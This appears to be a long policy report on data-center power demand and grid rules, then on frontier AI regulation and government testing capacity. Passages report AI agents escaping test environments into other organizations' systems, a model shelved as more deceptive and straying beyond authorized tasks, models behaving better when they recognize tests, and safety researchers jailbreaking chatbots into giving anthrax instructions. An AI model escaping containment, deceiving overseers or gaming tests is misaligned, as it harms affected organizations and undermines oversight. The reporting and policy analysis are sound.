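So many data centers wanted to come to central Ohio that the utility AEP Ohio stopped signing new agreements with them in 2023. In July 2025 the state's regulator approved a tariff for data centers above 25 MW. They must pay for at least 85% of the power they say they need, even if they use less, for up to 12 years, including a four-year period for building up demand. They must also show that they can afford this, and they must pay a fee if they cancel. The data center industry objected that the tariff singled it out from other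 large customers.

After the tariff took effect, AEP Ohio's list of prospective data center demand fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. The drop is good evidence that the earlier number was inflated, though some of the missing 17 GW may have moved to utilities with easier terms. The tariff protects other customers well against projects that never open, but less well against those that close early, because its twelve-year term is much shorter than the life of a transmission line.

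### PJM's year of plans and rejections

By late 2025, PJM faced a possible power shortage as well as the question of who would pay. Some developers wanted to avoid the wait for transmission by building next to a power plant and taking electricity directly from it, which is known as co-location. PJM's rules did not make clear what service these sites could get or what they should pay to use the grid as backup.

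On December 18, 2025, FERC ordered PJM to write clear rules for data centers located beside power plants. Beveridge & Diamond's *FERC Orders PJM to Create Clear Rules for Co-Located Data Centers* describes three new kinds of transmission service. The first lets a data center use spare grid capacity until the utility finishes the upgrades needed to serve it fully. The second lets a data center reserve a fixed amount of grid power and rely on its own plant for the rest. For example, a 500 MW data center with 400 MW of generation beside it might reserve 100 MW. The third works like the second, except that PJM can interrupt the reserved power.

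The temporary service should save the most time. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* explains that a large data center taking ordinary service would probably have had to wait for every necessary upgrade. But a co-located site that takes the output of an existing plant can still leave other customers short of power, because the rest of the region must replace what it takes. Co-location therefore helps most when the plant is new.

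In January 2026 the governors of PJM's 13 states and the White House called for an emergency auction by September. They wanted it to offer new plants a guaranteed price for 15 years, and to charge suppliers serving new data centers that had neither brought their own power nor agreed to cut their use in a shortage. PJM's board announced similar plans the same day.

PJM's independent market monitor, which watches the markets for abuse, had proposed a stricter rule that would make large loads wait in a queue until there were enough power plants and lines to serve them. The board chose other measures, and FERC denied the monitor's complaint, as RTO Insider reported. A queue would have been the most dependable protection against shortages, but it would also have kept out data centers willing to switch off whenever the grid was under strain.

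### FERC's orders to six grid operators

On June 18, 2026, FERC told PJM and five other grid operators to justify their rules for large loads or propose better ones. The six regions serve nearly two-thirds of the country's electricity demand (Wilson and Li 2026, *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*). The orders define a large load as a new business customer of 50 MW or more that connects at high voltage and is not co-located with a power plant. FERC suggests finishing grid studies in 60 to 90 days and raising the required deposits as a project advances, so that speculative applicants drop out early. It also wants standard agreements that commit large loads to a minimum payment toward grid upgrades, much as AEP Ohio's tariff does.

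FERC chose separate orders over a single national rule because it could act faster that way, according to Linklaters (2026). This also let it build on progress in the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the central United States. The Power Pool already had a study process for large loads, and earlier that month FERC had approved a service that lets them connect before all the power plants and lines needed to serve them are ready. These loads must accept interruptions, and the service lasts at most seven years, which gives them a reason to arrange a permanent supply.

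### The emergency purchase

PJM's capacity auction for the year starting in June 2028 fell 6,831 MW short. On July 31, PJM asked FERC to approve a one-time purchase to fill the gap, with contracts of up to 15 years and an average price of no more than $555 per megawatt per day (American Public Power Association, 2026). At that maximum price, 6,831 MW would cost about $1.4 billion a year, or $21 billion over 15 years.

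The grid operator PJM had planned to accept offers from September 30. The day before, FERC approved the plan but suspended it for five months, partly over how PJM would divide the cost and what collateral electricity suppliers would have to post. *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (Howland, 2026) reported the chair's frustration with PJM.

FERC rejected most of a companion plan on October 9. The plan would have required large loads without matching new generation to cut their use during a shortage before PJM took other emergency steps. FERC said the proposal intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). It accepted PJM's definition of a large load and a registry of such customers (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Practice*). PJM can therefore list these customers but has no approved rule for cutting their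 use first.

On October 29, PJM filed an amended plan for the emergency purchase. PJM (2026) now plans to open bidding on March 1, 2027, settle the amount on April 28 and announce the results on May 10. It would charge suppliers based on the growth in large loads between the summer of 2026 and the year starting in June 2028.

Days later, the need for most of the purchase came into doubt. Utilities had lowered their forecasts for large loads, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies calculated that PJM might have to buy as little as 630 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). At the same price limit, this would cost about $1.9 billion over 15 years instead of $21 billion.

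If FERC had approved the plan outright in September, PJM might have signed long contracts for far more power than the region needed. But the lower forecasts could also be wrong. PJM's revised plan would charge suppliers based on their expected growth in large loads, which gives utilities a reason to be cautious about what they report. If they leave out projects that do get built, PJM will buy too little capacity. PJM could reduce both risks by buying some capacity now and holding another auction once more data centers have signed contracts or started construction. However, a plant that takes five years to build may not be ready in time if PJM waits for the later auction to buy its capacity.

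### The filings of November 16

On November 16 PJM answered FERC's June order with a plan called Fast Energization. PJM would study new power plants and large loads together and cut the expected time from two years to one. Applicants would have to provide money and proof of readiness earlier, and states could see which upgrades data centers had caused. PJM (2026) asked FERC to rule within 120 days.

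Studying new power plants and data centers together makes engineering sense, because a plant built near a data center may remove the need for a line that either would have required alone. But Miller (2026), writing for a trade association of corporate electricity buyers, argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that PJM's plan would slow down both new generation and customers' connections. PJM's one-year timeline is a projection, and a problem with one large project could delay many others in a combined queue.

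Other grid operators focused on flexible demand, customers who bring their own power, and clearer costs, according to Howland (2026) in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. Patel (2026) reported in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* that five operators in all had submitted reforms by November 19. All of these reforms are still proposals.

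In a second filing that day, PJM proposed requiring large computing sites to stay connected to the grid through ordinary disturbances. On July 22, after a routine disturbance, data centers using nearly 3.9 GW had switched to their own generators at almost the same time. Their protective equipment does this to keep the computers running, but losing so much demand at once disturbs the grid's voltage and frequency. PJM kept the system stable, though the event affected the grid across the eastern United States. The rule would take effect in January 2027, and existing sites would get at least a year to comply. It would likely be worth having even if the forecast AI demand never arrives, because the data centers that caused the problem already exist.

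### Data centers that can cut their use

Utilities build for the few hours a year when demand is highest, and much of the grid's capacity goes unused the rest of the time. If data centers could cut their power use during those hours, the existing grid could serve many more of them.

In February 2025, researchers at Duke University estimated how much new demand the US grid could take if that demand were reduced at peak times. They added a constant new load to past hourly demand in 22 grid regions, which cover about 95% of US peak demand, and counted how often the total would have exceeded each region's previous seasonal peak. They assumed that the new load would be reduced by just enough to keep the total below that peak. If these reductions came to 0.25% of the electricity the new load could have used in a year, the grid could take 76 GW. This rose to 98 GW at 0.5% and 126 GW at 1%.

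Cutting 0.25% of a year's power use equals about 22 hours of complete shutdown. In practice the cuts would be partial and spread over more hours, averaging about two hours each. PJM had the most room for new demand of any region, with 18 GW if cuts rose to 0.5%, or more than half of the growth it expects by 2030.

The Duke researchers acknowledged that their estimate leaves out limits on individual transmission lines. A region may have spare power while the only line into a suburb is full. Critics also doubt that companies will idle chips worth billions of dollars, especially while customers are waiting to use them. The seasonal peak is also a poor guide to what a grid can supply in spring and fall, when owners take plants and lines out of service for maintenance.

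PJM's experience supports the objection about maintenance. Its operations planning director, Christopher Pilong, told FERC in October that constant demand from data centers was "like a rising sea level". Unusually hot weather from October 12 to 14 had led to emergency procedures while equipment was out of service, and Pilong said this would not have happened two or three years earlier. The 76 GW is therefore better read as an upper estimate of the room available than as the amount of demand utilities could safely connect now.

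Some computing can wait, though. Training a model can pause or slow down for an hour with little harm, whereas a chatbot user expects an immediate answer. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, the software company Emerald AI cut the power use of 256 AI chips by 25% for three hours while keeping the more urgent jobs running. A commercial data center, by comparison, may have hundreds of thousands of chips and many tenants with different contracts. PJM is working with Emerald AI and several data centers on larger tests, including one at an Nvidia site in Manassas, Virginia (PJM 2026).

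Batteries and on-site generators can also reduce the power a data center draws from the grid without slowing its computers. But most backup generators burn diesel, and air pollution permits usually limit how long they can run. Reducing demand gradually on a grid operator's instruction is very different from what happened on July 22, when thousands of megawatts of demand disappeared without warning. The Southwest Power Pool normally limits changes in a large load's demand to 20 MW a minute to prevent such sudden swings.

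A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, makes some power cuts compulsory for new customers of 75 MW or more. Those connecting after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut their power during a shortage that would otherwise force it to black out other customers. Before a shortage becomes that severe, the state's grid operator can also order sites with backup generation to use it or reduce their demand. Applicants must disclose duplicate requests within Texas and pay at least $100,000 toward the grid study.

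The Texas law protects households in a crisis like the winter storm of 2021, when millions of Texans lost power. It does less to reduce the need for new construction, because planners can't treat emergency cuts as a normal way of meeting demand. Agreements in which a data center accepts specific limits on its power use in return for a faster connection would reduce that need more. Texas is separately changing its studies to assess large loads in batches, so that engineers can consider their combined effect.

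### Who pays

Data centers usually pay for the equipment that connects their own site. The dispute is about the shared grid and the price of power. FERC can set transmission charges but leaves retail bills to the states. PJM can bill electricity suppliers, but not individual data centers, for an emergency purchase. If a state does nothing, a supplier may spread the charge over all its customers.

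Consumer advocates from five states complained that FERC's June order to PJM did not settle how to divide the cost of network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). The order does require better information about costs, which would help state regulators that want to charge data centers more, but not customers in states that prefer to attract investment with low rates.

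Even if data centers paid for every line and plant they need, their demand would still raise the price of capacity for everyone else. Suppose existing customers need 100,000 MW of capacity at $100 per megawatt per day, and new data centers push the auction price to $150. The existing customers then pay an extra $1.8 billion a year for the same amount of capacity. Because the auctions count forecast demand, households can pay for demand that never arrives, even if their utility builds nothing. PJM's market monitor attributed $23.1 billion of the cost of three recent auctions to data centers, including those that PJM expected but nobody had yet built.

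The industry replies that large customers can lower bills by sharing the fixed costs of the grid. Some evidence supports this. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that states where electricity demand had grown fastest since 2019 tended to have smaller price rises. We would expect this where the grid had spare capacity, but it is a poor guide to PJM in 2026, where new demand requires new plants and lines and the auctions already fail to secure enough capacity.

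Several AI companies have promised to cover the cost. Microsoft said in January 2026 that it would ask utilities to charge it enough to keep its data centers from raising residential bills, and Anthropic made a similar promise in February. In March, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a pledge at the White House to supply or pay for the new generation they need. They also promised to pay for grid upgrades, whether or not they use the power.

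These promises cover the right costs, including the cost of demand that doesn't arrive. But households cannot enforce the promises, which also don't bind developers that never signed them. If a company promises to cover price rises, somebody must also calculate how much of a rise it caused, which is difficult in an auction with thousands of buyers and sellers. State regulators could turn the pledges into contracts with minimum payments and collateral, so that the money would still be available if a company failed or changed its plans.

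Indiana has a more formal way of separating the costs. In November 2026 FERC authorized a new company, NiSource GenCo, to supply power for large customers of the utility NIPSCO. Keeping the plants for these customers separate from those that serve households should make it easier to see who owes what. How well this protects households will depend on the contracts, especially who bears the loss if a data center leaves before its plant is paid off.

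### Local opposition and Ireland's conditions

Residents often object to data centers for reasons that a fair electricity tariff does not address, such as noise, water use, diesel fumes and the loss of farmland. Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs, counted $98 billion of US projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025. Delayed projects may still go ahead, so this total does not measure lost investment. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large data center after residents protested about water and power, but the developer continued to pursue the site without the city.

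Such disputes make demand harder to forecast. A utility can have a signed contract and a finished grid study for a site that never gets planning permission. Developers also tend to negotiate in secret to keep land prices down, so residents may learn of a project only after the utility has begun planning for it. Earlier disclosure would help the utility judge which projects face serious resistance, though it would also give opponents more time to organize.

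Ireland has dealt with the uncertainty by requiring much more of data centers. Data centers used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, and the grid operator had already largely stopped accepting new ones around Dublin. In December 2025 the Irish energy regulator set out conditions for new connections. A large data center must provide generation or storage, on its site or nearby, that can match the demand it has requested and supply power to the market. It must also meet 80% of its annual demand from new renewable projects in Ireland, and has six years to reach that share.

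Under these conditions, the public pays less if a data center is canceled, because the developer was responsible for the power plant as well as the computers. Generation that can run on demand also helps the grid at peak times. But the conditions favor companies rich enough to finance a power plant, and much of the new generation will probably burn gas, at least at first. Ireland could also turn some projects away because it already had a large data center industry. A region trying to attract its first data centers may be less willing to impose such conditions, particularly if a neighboring utility offers a connection without them.

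## What must developers of the most capable models do before and after release?

A handful of companies develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Until recently, those companies decided for themselves what to test and what to publish. California and the European Union now impose legal duties on them. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, and members of Congress have proposed letting the federal government stop a release.

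### Disclosure, testing and approval

Disclosure is the lightest kind of regulation. Developers must publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, but officials do not judge whether a model is safe. Journalists, customers and employees can then compare what a company promised with what it did. This works only if the procedures are specific enough for outsiders to recognize a breach and if officials read the reports. The law must also punish false statements and protect employees who expose them, because outsiders seldom know what a company has left out.

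In outside testing, someone other than the developer examines the model or the company's safety work. Testers who can only send questions to a public chatbot learn much less than those who can read internal records, interview staff and try the model with its safeguards off. Testers also need scarce skills and some protection from the company that pays them. Someone must then act on a bad result, which New York City's law on hiring software never required.

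Requiring developers to get approval before release takes everything that outside testing needs, plus a standard for acceptable risk, a deadline for decisions and a court to hear appeals. Without a deadline, an understaffed agency could block a model by never reviewing it. The standard is the hardest part. US aviation rules require that a failure which would destroy an airliner be "extremely improbable", which engineers generally take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate such odds from component tests and decades of accident records, but nobody can yet calculate the odds that a model will help someone make a biological weapon.

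A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers if a problem appears, but once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine the model's behavior, anyone can copy them and no regulator can recall them. The case for checks before release is therefore much stronger for these open-weight models. Developers also use new models internally before releasing them, sometimes for months, and a rule that starts at release does not cover that period.

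### Three state laws on one template

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 1, 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. The three laws share the same core definitions and requirements, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so a developer that complies with California's law has already done much of what the other two require.

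The laws cover companies that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Most of the duties apply only to companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. New York originally used a different test and much higher fines, but it changed both in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. The revenue test exempts small companies from most of these duties, but that includes any well-funded startup that trains a dangerous model before it has many customers.

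The states differ most clearly in their deadlines for reporting incidents. California allows 15 days from discovery, according to a comparison on the legal site Mondaq, while the other two allow 72 hours. The Illinois column below follows the text that the state Senate passed.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration in January 2027, safety framework and audits in January 2028 |
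| Who has the full duties | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The same | The same |
| What they must disclose | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Much the same, and a new state office can write further rules | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone may be about to die | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone may be about to die or suffer serious injury |
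| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Much of what a developer must do depends on a document it writes itself. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must publish a framework that describes how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to reduce the risk, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. A catastrophe means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework. Developers therefore have a reason to keep their commitments vague, because promising to halt work when a model reaches a certain test score creates a legal risk that promising to consider appropriate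 measures almost entirely avoids.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on site and may restrict its notes. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

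These are sensible protections, but the developer still picks its auditor and can pick a more agreeable one next year. The audit also covers only whether the developer obeyed the law and followed its framework, so a company could follow a weak framework, pass its audit and release a dangerous model.

Two smaller provisions in Illinois deserve copying. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the state a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They must also share the cost of administering the law, so supervision depends less on what the legislature budgets each year.

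### Europe's larger fines

The EU's AI Act covers more models. The Act sets no minimum revenue for developers, and it presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of such models must test them, including by attacking them as an adversary would. They must also reduce the risks they find, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

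A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta refused to sign, specifies the deadlines. Companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Under the code, developers should also give the European Commission a safety report on a model by the time it goes on sale. In most cases, outside evaluators must also have tested the model by then.

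These duties have existed since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). The Commission could fine a company with $20 billion in annual revenue up to $600 million, while Illinois could fine it at most $1 million for a first violation.

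The Commission may soon use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that it plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and into other organizations' systems. The Commission had already asked them how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

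Some lawyers think the Act does not apply, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase describes deliberate trials outside the laboratory, and a developer could argue that it does not include an accident. The exemption would be harder to invoke for a model that was already on sale when the test went wrong. If the companies win this argument, Europe's rules will not cover some of the most worrying behavior of 2026.

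### Promises at the White House

The federal government has relied on voluntary measures. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to share new models with the government for up to 30 days before a wider release (Scientific American, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The order applies to models with advanced hacking abilities and forbids officials from treating the arrangement as a license (The Washington Times, 2026).

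On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control. First, companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. Second, an internal team should check that this monitoring works. Third, an outside auditor should check it again. Fourth, a committee of independent board members should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

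Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei signed for Anthropic but called it only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. According to the accord itself, it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

In December the companies each agreed to form their internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

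Companies will hire auditors a month before they have standards to audit against, which is a little odd. Little time may be lost, since auditors usually need some weeks to learn how a company works. A bigger weakness is that each company sets its own minimum, so audits need not be comparable. The accord also does not bind companies that did not sign it, including Microsoft, Amazon and all Chinese developers. Its main value may be that, if the auditors get real access, they and the companies will learn how to examine a frontier developer before any American law requires it.

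### Three bills in Congress

Eleven AI bills cleared committee in Congress over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By December there were three serious proposals on frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block a dangerous model.

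The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive. Independent organizations would evaluate models, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards. The regulator could therefore have the power to block a model but no agreed definition of what makes one too dangerous to release, and a court might then find a ban arbitrary.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also use independent organizations, but it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. If so, companies act as if they cannot easily refuse the voluntary review, and a law with deadlines and a right of appeal might protect them better.

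The SAFE AI Act goes further than either. Its sponsors, two Democrats and the Republican Celeste Maloy, released an outline on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models both before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards. The government could also require a developer to limit how fast its models' abilities grow and to keep people meaningfully in charge of research, which could rule out fully automated AI development.

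Most of the SAFE Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, but the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately. If Congress passed it in the spring of 2027, most of its duties would begin in the fall of 2028. That is slow for AI, but the government would need the time to find and vet evaluators and agree on what they should test.

### Anthropic's aviation model

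Anthropic has proposed rules modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Under Amodei's June 2026 version, qualified outsiders would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or deter its release, but only on those four grounds and with safeguards against political favoritism. Developers would also have to secure their models' weights and report incidents promptly.

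Amodei left open who would do the testing. A government agency could do it, or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. Private testers could pay salaries closer to those at AI companies and try different methods, which is valuable while nobody knows the best one. But they would need developers as customers, and a developer will not willingly hire the strictest tester.

The FAA delegates much of the work of certifying aircraft to manufacturers' own employees. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a congressional investigation found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the plane's flight-control software and that the arrangement created conflicts of interest. Licensed inspectors from a separate company would be more independent than an AI developer's own employees, and more so if the government assigned them to developers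 and paid them from a common fund.

The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in the fall did not include licensing. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Bullock, a proponent of radical optionality, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would have to consider the harm a ban would do to the developer, its users and the public. The draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market.

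A regulator could have the power to stop a release for a few weeks, but need a judge's approval to stop it for longer. The regulator could then act without waiting for a court case, which matters because a model can spread in a day. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a good reason to want a court involved.

After the criticism, an Anthropic official said the draft's language on state laws was not precise enough and that the company would revise it. In November, Amodei asked for considerably more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including evaluators inside AI companies, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

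### Should federal law override the states?

Congress has been more divided over whether to override state AI laws than over the safety duties themselves. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published a narrower draft that would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still have regulated how people use AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), so laws on hiring software could have survived.

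The case for replacing state laws with a single federal one is stronger for frontier models than for most products, because a developer trains one model for the whole country and cannot sensibly build a separate one for Illinois. The June draft would also have replaced the three state laws with similar federal duties, with fines of up to $1 million a day, harsher than those in any of the state laws. State attorneys general would have kept the power to enforce the federal duties.

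Opponents worried more about the draft's effect on future state laws than on existing ones. Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) said it would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. Illinois had just added audits to California's template, and under the draft no state could have added further requirements until the three years were up. In September, Carson's group and others wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go beyond federal law. Their letter argued that recent voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026).

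The FRONTIER Act that Trahan and Obernolte introduced in July would have overridden the three state laws, and so would Anthropic's draft. But by December, none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws, and Obernolte did not sponsor Trahan's revised version. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms and will take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to last but thinks a federal standard has become possible. Any such standard would still need either the signature of a president who wants companies to regulate themselves or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

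Illinois has a compromise that Congress could use. If a federal rule on incident reports and outside audits is at least as strict as the state's, a developer can declare that it will follow the federal rule, and the state will count that as compliance. Developers then need only one set of reports. The state keeps its own law in case a later administration weakens the federal rule.

### What happened in 2026

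The accidents of 2026 are an awkward test for all of these laws. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models under test reached the internet and entered other organizations' systems without permission. Mascellino notes that Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents.

The state laws probably would not have required any of these reports. Illinois defines a critical safety incident mainly by its consequences, such as a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The one exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe. A model that breaks into a company's server and hurts nobody will usually fall outside the definition. California's definition is almost the same. The three companies disclosed their accidents anyway, but nobody outside the industry can tell whether other developers had similar accidents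 and did not disclose them.

Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses as well as crashes. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which pilots and controllers can report their own mistakes, with some protection from penalties. An AI version would need a clear trigger for reporting, so that trivial reports don't bury the important ones. Any unauthorized access to an outside organization's system would be a reasonable trigger, and would have covered the 2026 cases.

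These accidents happened during tests, so a license required only for release could not have prevented them. The SAFE Act's checks before internal use come closer to preventing them. But any tester, including a government one, can set up a test environment badly, so the rules should cover how testers contain a model during testing.

Internal tests can also stop a release. In September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, though no regulator had ordered it to. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

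A day later, as Basu notes, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Both reports can be true, because a company's willingness to act on its own test results may depend on how closely people are watching, and by late September many people were watching OpenAI. The public learned of the earlier warnings from a newspaper, which is a good argument for the whistleblower protections in the state laws.

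The most informative outside testing so far came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) agreed with this as a best guess, but attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

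If METR is right, the margin of safety will shrink as models improve, even if Anthropic stays just as careful. A compliance audit of the kind Illinois requires could easily miss this, because Anthropic may have followed its own procedures. METR also learned of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made the company's monitoring look weaker, so readers who relied on disclosure alone would have been too reassured.

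### Tests that miss the danger

METR's doubts support a general objection to testing, that a clean result proves little. Suppose testers give a model 1,000 realistic tasks and it never misbehaves. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. If customers then give the model a million tasks a day, it could misbehave in 3,000 of them. Models can also sometimes recognize a test and may behave better in it than in actual use.

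Tests are more useful for detecting dangerous abilities than for ruling them out. If a model finds serious flaws in banking software during a test, that is enough to show it can. A failure to find them is weaker evidence, because the model might have succeeded with better instructions or more computing time. A law that required developers to prove a model safe would therefore either stop every release or lead to proofs that aren't credible. A more realistic law would require specified tests, block any model that shows a dangerous ability and lacks adequate safeguards, and require continued monitoring of the models that pass.

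Fixed lists of tests also go out of date. The leaked Anthropic draft had this fault because only Congress could have changed its requirements. New York's new state office can update its rules, provided it has staff who understand the models.

### Capture and delay

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was asking for rules that would protect it from competitors, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Large developers can afford lawyers and auditors, and they know better than any official which tests their models will pass. The state laws partly address this objection by exempting companies with less than $500 million in revenue from most duties. The testing requirement in Anthropic's June proposal has no such exemption because it depends only on computing power.

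Critics of the leaked draft feared a different kind of capture, in which a company helps write rules too weak to constrain it. Having the government set the standards and assign the evaluators would help with both problems, because a large company would have less chance to make the tests hard for others or easy for itself.

Sacks has also said that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America", as CGTN (2026) reported. How true this is depends on the rule. Illinois lets a developer meet its reporting duty for a new model with the technical report that leading companies already publish, so the extra work is small. A mandatory 30-day wait is a bigger burden, because a company that releases a model every three months would lose a third of the time it has to sell each one before the next arrives. Customers would also have to wait, including those who want to use the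 new model to find and fix flaws in their own software. Regulators could avoid much of this delay by testing a model while the developer is still running its final checks.

Delay is harder to justify when competitors abroad do not face it. American regulators could require a Chinese company to have a model tested before selling access to it in the United States, but if the company publishes the weights, anyone can download them. Testing would still be worthwhile because it could help banks and hospitals find out which attacks to prepare for.

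## Do governments have the people, information and authority to act?

Most rules for frontier models rely on public officials to enforce them. To act on a warning, a government needs staff who understand the technology, information that companies might prefer to withhold, and the legal authority to intervene. It must also act quickly, because a developer may replace a model within months. At the end of 2026, Britain has a strong testing staff but no legal power over developers. The European Union has that power but few staff. The United States, where most leading developers are headquartered, has a small testing center that depends on their cooperation.

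### Three public testers

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, launched what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023. Its website lists more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to public supercomputers. Part of its work is trying to defeat models' safeguards. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts using software to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax. Getting hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot took about six hours. The institute has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, and it reports them to the developers to fix.

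But the institute works only with what companies choose to share. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) warn in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it cannot compel anyone to hand over a model, and that its early access has been under threat. Developers also don't tell the institute's researchers how they train their models.

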